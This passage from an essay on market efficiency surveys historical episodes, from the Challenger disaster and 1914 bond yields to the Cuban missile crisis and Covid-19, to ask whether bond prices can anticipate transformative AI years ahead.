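| Lockheed | Ground support | 9% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 12% | 6.1% | 2.5% |

In June a presidential commission blamed the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters. The company depended more on NASA than the other shuttle contractors did, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5% in its share price. The rest of the fall seems to reflect investors' sound judgement that the company was to blame. Morton Thiokol lost $200 million of market value on the day of the disaster, roughly what the disaster eventually cost it in settlements, repairs and lost contracts.

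But the market singled out Morton Thiokol only after the explosion. NASA and the company had known about the weak seals for at least a year, and the company's engineers recommended a delay on the morning of the launch because of the cold. None of this had lowered the share price. The day before the explosion, a financial newspaper reported that analysts at the broker Kidder Peabody were quite bullish on the company. Maloney and Mulherin could not find out who brought the information to the market afterwards. They found no reported insider sales that day, and everyone who sold in the minutes before the trading halt avoided a combined loss of only about $114,000. Luck may also have helped, since a trader who picked one of the four companies at random would have had a one in four chance of being right.

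The other example comes from the economist Armen Alchian, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. Alchian wanted to know which metal fuelled America's new hydrogen bomb, so he compared the share prices of companies that produced the candidate metals. Lithium Corporation of America's share price stood out, and lithium was the right answer. RAND suppressed the paper he wrote about his finding.

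Newhard (2014) reconstructed the lost study in *The stock market speaks*. The shares cost $5.13 at the end of 1953 and $8.88 just before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954. They reached $13.13 by 23 March and ended the year at $28.75. The price therefore rose 461% over the whole of 1954, and 224% from just before the test to the end of the year. Chow and colleagues instead give 461% as the rise after the tests were announced. They also write that there was no public information about lithium, but *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain it.

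Traders may have bid up the lithium company's shares because its sales were growing, without knowing anything about bombs. *Explosive returns* (Struby 2024) tested the price rise of late 1953, when Alchian remembered doing his study. It found unusually high returns from mid-November, but the result weakens if the period used to define normal returns ends a month earlier. On 30 November the company also reported revenue per share eight times higher than a year before. Investors who had heard about its full order book would have had reason to buy.

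Both episodes concern single companies, and traders who judged correctly did not have to wait long. The commission settled who was to blame in less than five months, and Lithium Corporation's sales doubled between 1954 and 1955. Some people also already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so traders have no equivalent secret to uncover. AI companies do, however, know more than the public about their unreleased models.

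### Government bonds before the First World War

The summer of 1914 is a harder test because the war was enormous and affected almost every asset. Investors knew what a great war would do to them. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes an 1885 analysis from *The Economist* that predicted heavy government borrowing, falling bond prices and a possible Russian bankruptcy and revolution. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25% to 50%.

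London's bond market hardly reacted to the approach of the First World War. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) reports that British government bonds, known as consols, yielded 3.33% on 26 June 1914, two days before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and still yielded 3.33% on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Ferguson found that the English-language press first suggested the crisis might harm markets on 22 July, in *The Times*. Only Austrian bonds had moved much by then, with yields rising from 4.65% on 10 July to 4.94% a week later.

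By 31 July 1914, when the London Stock Exchange closed for five months, the consol yield had reached 3.55%. Consols paid £2.50 a year forever, so their price had dropped from about £75 to £70, or 6%. If investors accepted Bloch's estimate that a great war would cut prices by 25% to 50%, that drop implies the probability of such a war had risen by only 12 to 25 percentage points. Russia had already begun to mobilise, and Germany declared war on it the next day. Investors who kept British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation by 1920.

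One can defend these investors by arguing that the war was unlikely until a few weeks before it began. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a war between the great powers, and anyone who sold bonds each time would have lost money. Ferguson argues that historians have explained the war so thoroughly that it now looks almost inevitable, whereas well-informed people at the time did not see it coming. Investors could have sensibly estimated a small risk of war and still accepted ordinary yields. If they thought there was a 2% chance each year of a war that would cut the value of their bonds by 40%, they would have wanted only about 0.8 percentage points of extra yield, which nobody could have distinguished within a yield of 3.3%.

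That defence is weaker for the longer trend. In *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He concluded that none of the reasons he considered, including the gold standard and the growing separation of national bond markets, explained why investors in London were so slow to recognise the risk in 1914.

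Investors did better in the 1930s. German bonds in London began to fall almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to fall in 1935. Some of this was due to defaults and the Depression, but *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) found that Nordic bond yields also reflected increases in the risk of war around major political events. Ferguson suggests that investors had learned from 1914, and that they remember such lessons for only about 25 years. Bond investors have no comparable experience of explosive growth or near-extinction.

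### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the closest parallel to the fear that AI will kill everyone. On 22 October President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. The public knew about the danger for six days, until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed down on 28 October. On 26 October Kennedy doubted that diplomacy would work. Even he did not know how dangerous an invasion of Cuba would have been, because American intelligence had missed the smaller nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had there to repel it.

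American share prices fell only modestly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) found that they dropped less on 23 October than on their worst days in May and June that year. It cites an estimate that the market fell by about 7% in all and had recovered most of the loss before Khrushchev gave way. Mexican share prices rose on 23 October. Burdekin and Siklos did find that uncertainty made the very worst days worse in the United States, Canada and Mexico, but they acknowledge that the overall moves do not seem to match the danger.

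Short-term government debt provides a sharper test. If investors had seen a 1% chance that nobody would be alive to collect their money, every Treasury security would have lost about 1% of its value. That loss would have added two percentage points to the annual yield on a six-month bill, but only 0.1 to the yield on a ten-year bond. The ten-year yield should have fallen by about 1.9 points relative to the six-month yield, or by about 20 points if investors had seen a 10% chance of extinction. Burdekin and Siklos report that the gap between the two yields was fairly stable during the crisis, apart from some sharp one-day rises. Treasury prices therefore show no sign that investors saw even a 1% chance of extinction.

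Perhaps investors thought the chance was lower than that. Gallup polls from around the time of the crisis and soon after suggest that Americans saw very little danger of war, with the figure at 5% in February 1963, about four months later. People who did fear a war may also have expected to survive it. Fear of a war that leaves survivors poorer can also increase demand for safe assets, which lowers their yields. But prices might have moved little even if the fear of extinction had been greater. As Burdekin and Siklos point out, short selling works poorly as a bet on near-total obliteration. Investors could still have sold everything and spent the money, but few could have spent a large fortune within six days.

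Two other findings suggest that people did take the danger seriously. Chow and colleagues mention a study in which companies based in likely Soviet target cities did worse on the stock market during the Cuban missile crisis. That fits a fear of limited war, in which somebody in an untouched city would survive to profit from having sold those shares. Raschky and Wang, whom Burdekin and Siklos cite, found slightly more births nine months later in American states near Cuba, and interpret this as a sign that people who faced a high risk of death had stopped planning for the future. If so, the fear changed private behaviour but hardly affected the price of government debt.

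### Covid-19

In early 2020 the stock market was slow to react to public information about the new coronavirus. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people and locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February, about 2% above its level on the day of the lockdown. Shares collapsed only after a large outbreak in Italy, falling 34% by 23 March. Ferguson (2020), in *1914 and 2020*, compares the pandemic with the First World War because both surprised most people despite numerous warnings.

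Bond investors had shown more concern. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of January to 1.6% on 19 February, as one would expect if some people were moving into safe assets.

Share investors had a reasonable case for staying calm about Covid-19 in January 2020. Health authorities had contained SARS in 2003, and more recent outbreaks of Ebola and swine flu had done little lasting damage to share prices. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would reduce share prices by a third, shares should have been only about 3% lower. Shares can fall by about that much in an ordinary bad week, and good economic news could have hidden the drop. Investors' calm is harder to defend in mid-February, when the virus had reached more than 20 countries and shares were still rising.

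The usual explanations for a slow market do not apply to this episode, because limits to arbitrage were small. A trader who foresaw the crash could have bet against the most heavily traded shares in the world, collected within five weeks and spent the winnings normally. If prices can fail to reflect public evidence under those conditions, they could presumably do so for longer when a bet takes a decade to pay off. But the delay was only about a month, and anyone who thinks bond investors have ignored good evidence about AI since 2023 is claiming that a mistake has lasted many times longer.

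The S&P 500 set a record on 18 August 2020, so investors who had ignored the virus and held their shares soon recovered their losses. It is therefore unclear whether investors were more wrong to be optimistic in February or to panic in March.

### Railways and the internet

Investors in new technologies have often recognised that something important was coming but misjudged who would profit or when. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Parliament then authorised thousands of miles of new track, much of which competed with existing lines. By 1850 the shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Passenger numbers had roughly tripled in the meantime, so investors were right that people would travel by train but had paid too much for railway shares.

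Much the same happened with the internet. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, rose more than sixfold between the start of 1995 and March 2000. It then fell 78% by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Even shares in Amazon, which later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, fell more than 90% after December 1999, and someone who bought at the peak waited about ten years to break even. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, such a rise and fall can happen even when investors are rational, so the price history alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

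These booms are poor support for the claim that markets underestimate new technology, because investors paid too much. Investors may have made the opposite error with Nvidia. Its value has risen so much since early 2023 that they either greatly underestimated demand for AI chips then or are overestimating it now.

None of these cases tests whether a market can foresee explosive growth. The railways and the internet changed how people lived, but the British and American economies kept growing by a few per cent a year, so a bond investor who ignored both technologies would not have misjudged growth by much.

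### Testing markets without choosing the cases

These events are a biased sample because they are all famous. People cite Challenger because investors appeared to identify the company responsible, and 1914 because investors failed to foresee the war. Few people write about the many times when investors worried and nothing happened, or when they were right to stay calm.

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) uses government bond yields to study every war between 1816 and 2007, rather than a selection. It finds that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war beforehand and were surprised when it began. It also finds that their predictions did not improve over those two centuries.

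That is important evidence, but a sample that contains only wars can make a market seem to have misjudged the risk even when it judged it perfectly. Suppose there are 100 crises, each with a 20% chance of ending in a war that would cut the price of a bond from £100 to £60. A market that judges this risk correctly will value the bond at £92 during every crisis. In the 20 crises that end in war, the price then falls by 35%, and investors appear to have been badly surprised. In the other 80, it rises by about 9%. A study of only the wars would find a large error every time, even though the errors average to zero across all 100 crises.

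Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) also argue, in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, that price swings after violence do not imply that the market had priced the risk wrongly, since conflict is inherently hard to predict. Chadefaux points out that a war may become less likely when people predict it, because governments have time to prevent it. If so, an unusually high share of the wars that do happen would be unexpected. The same could be true of AI disasters, if fear of them led governments to act.

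Other studies, whose samples include false alarms, suggest that markets do not habitually ignore danger. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* analysed seven million *New York Times* articles from 160 years and found that American shares tended to earn higher returns after the newspaper had written more about war. Investors therefore seem to mark shares down when they fear a war, which raises later returns for those who hold them. The effect is small, explaining 1.35% of the variation in returns. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* found that national stock markets were more likely to rise than to fall when a conflict broke out.

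Together, these studies suggest that investors notice the risk of war but are often surprised by its timing. They are weaker evidence about AI than their size might suggest, because investors could learn from hundreds of past wars roughly how often wars happen and what they cost.

### Forecasts ten years or more ahead

Most of this evidence covers weeks or months, but the AI argument relies on bonds that last for decades. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues wrote that they still wanted to see tests of market forecasts over longer horizons. Their own comparison of inflation-linked yields with later growth is one such test, but it covers only about ten separate decades, all with ordinary growth.

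Property contracts may contain the longest forecasts. Chow and colleagues point to research that uses land prices and leases to estimate how investors discount rents up to 1,000 years away. The discount rates are surprisingly low, certainly below 10% a year, and are no sign that buyers expect rents to become worthless soon. But nobody can sell land short, so the price may reflect only the most optimistic buyers. The research also measures what people pay, and nobody can yet check whether they were right.

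Individual bonds show how large a long-term error can be. In October 1981, 30-year US Treasury bonds yielded more than 15%. Consumer prices then rose by an average of only 3% a year for three decades, so buyers earned about 12 percentage points a year more than inflation. Investors had expected far more inflation than they got, demanded a very large premium for inflation risk, or both. Because of the joint hypothesis problem, we can't tell how much each contributed, but even a quarter of those 12 points would equal the three points that Cotra's 2022 timeline adds to the 30-year yield in Chow and colleagues' model.

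Choosing October 1981 relies on hindsight, because yields peaked then. A fair test would use every 30-year bond, but a century contains only three full 30-year periods that do not overlap. The record therefore gives some reason to expect bond prices to adjust within weeks or months once AI visibly changes growth, but much less reason to expect them to adjust ten or twenty years in advance.
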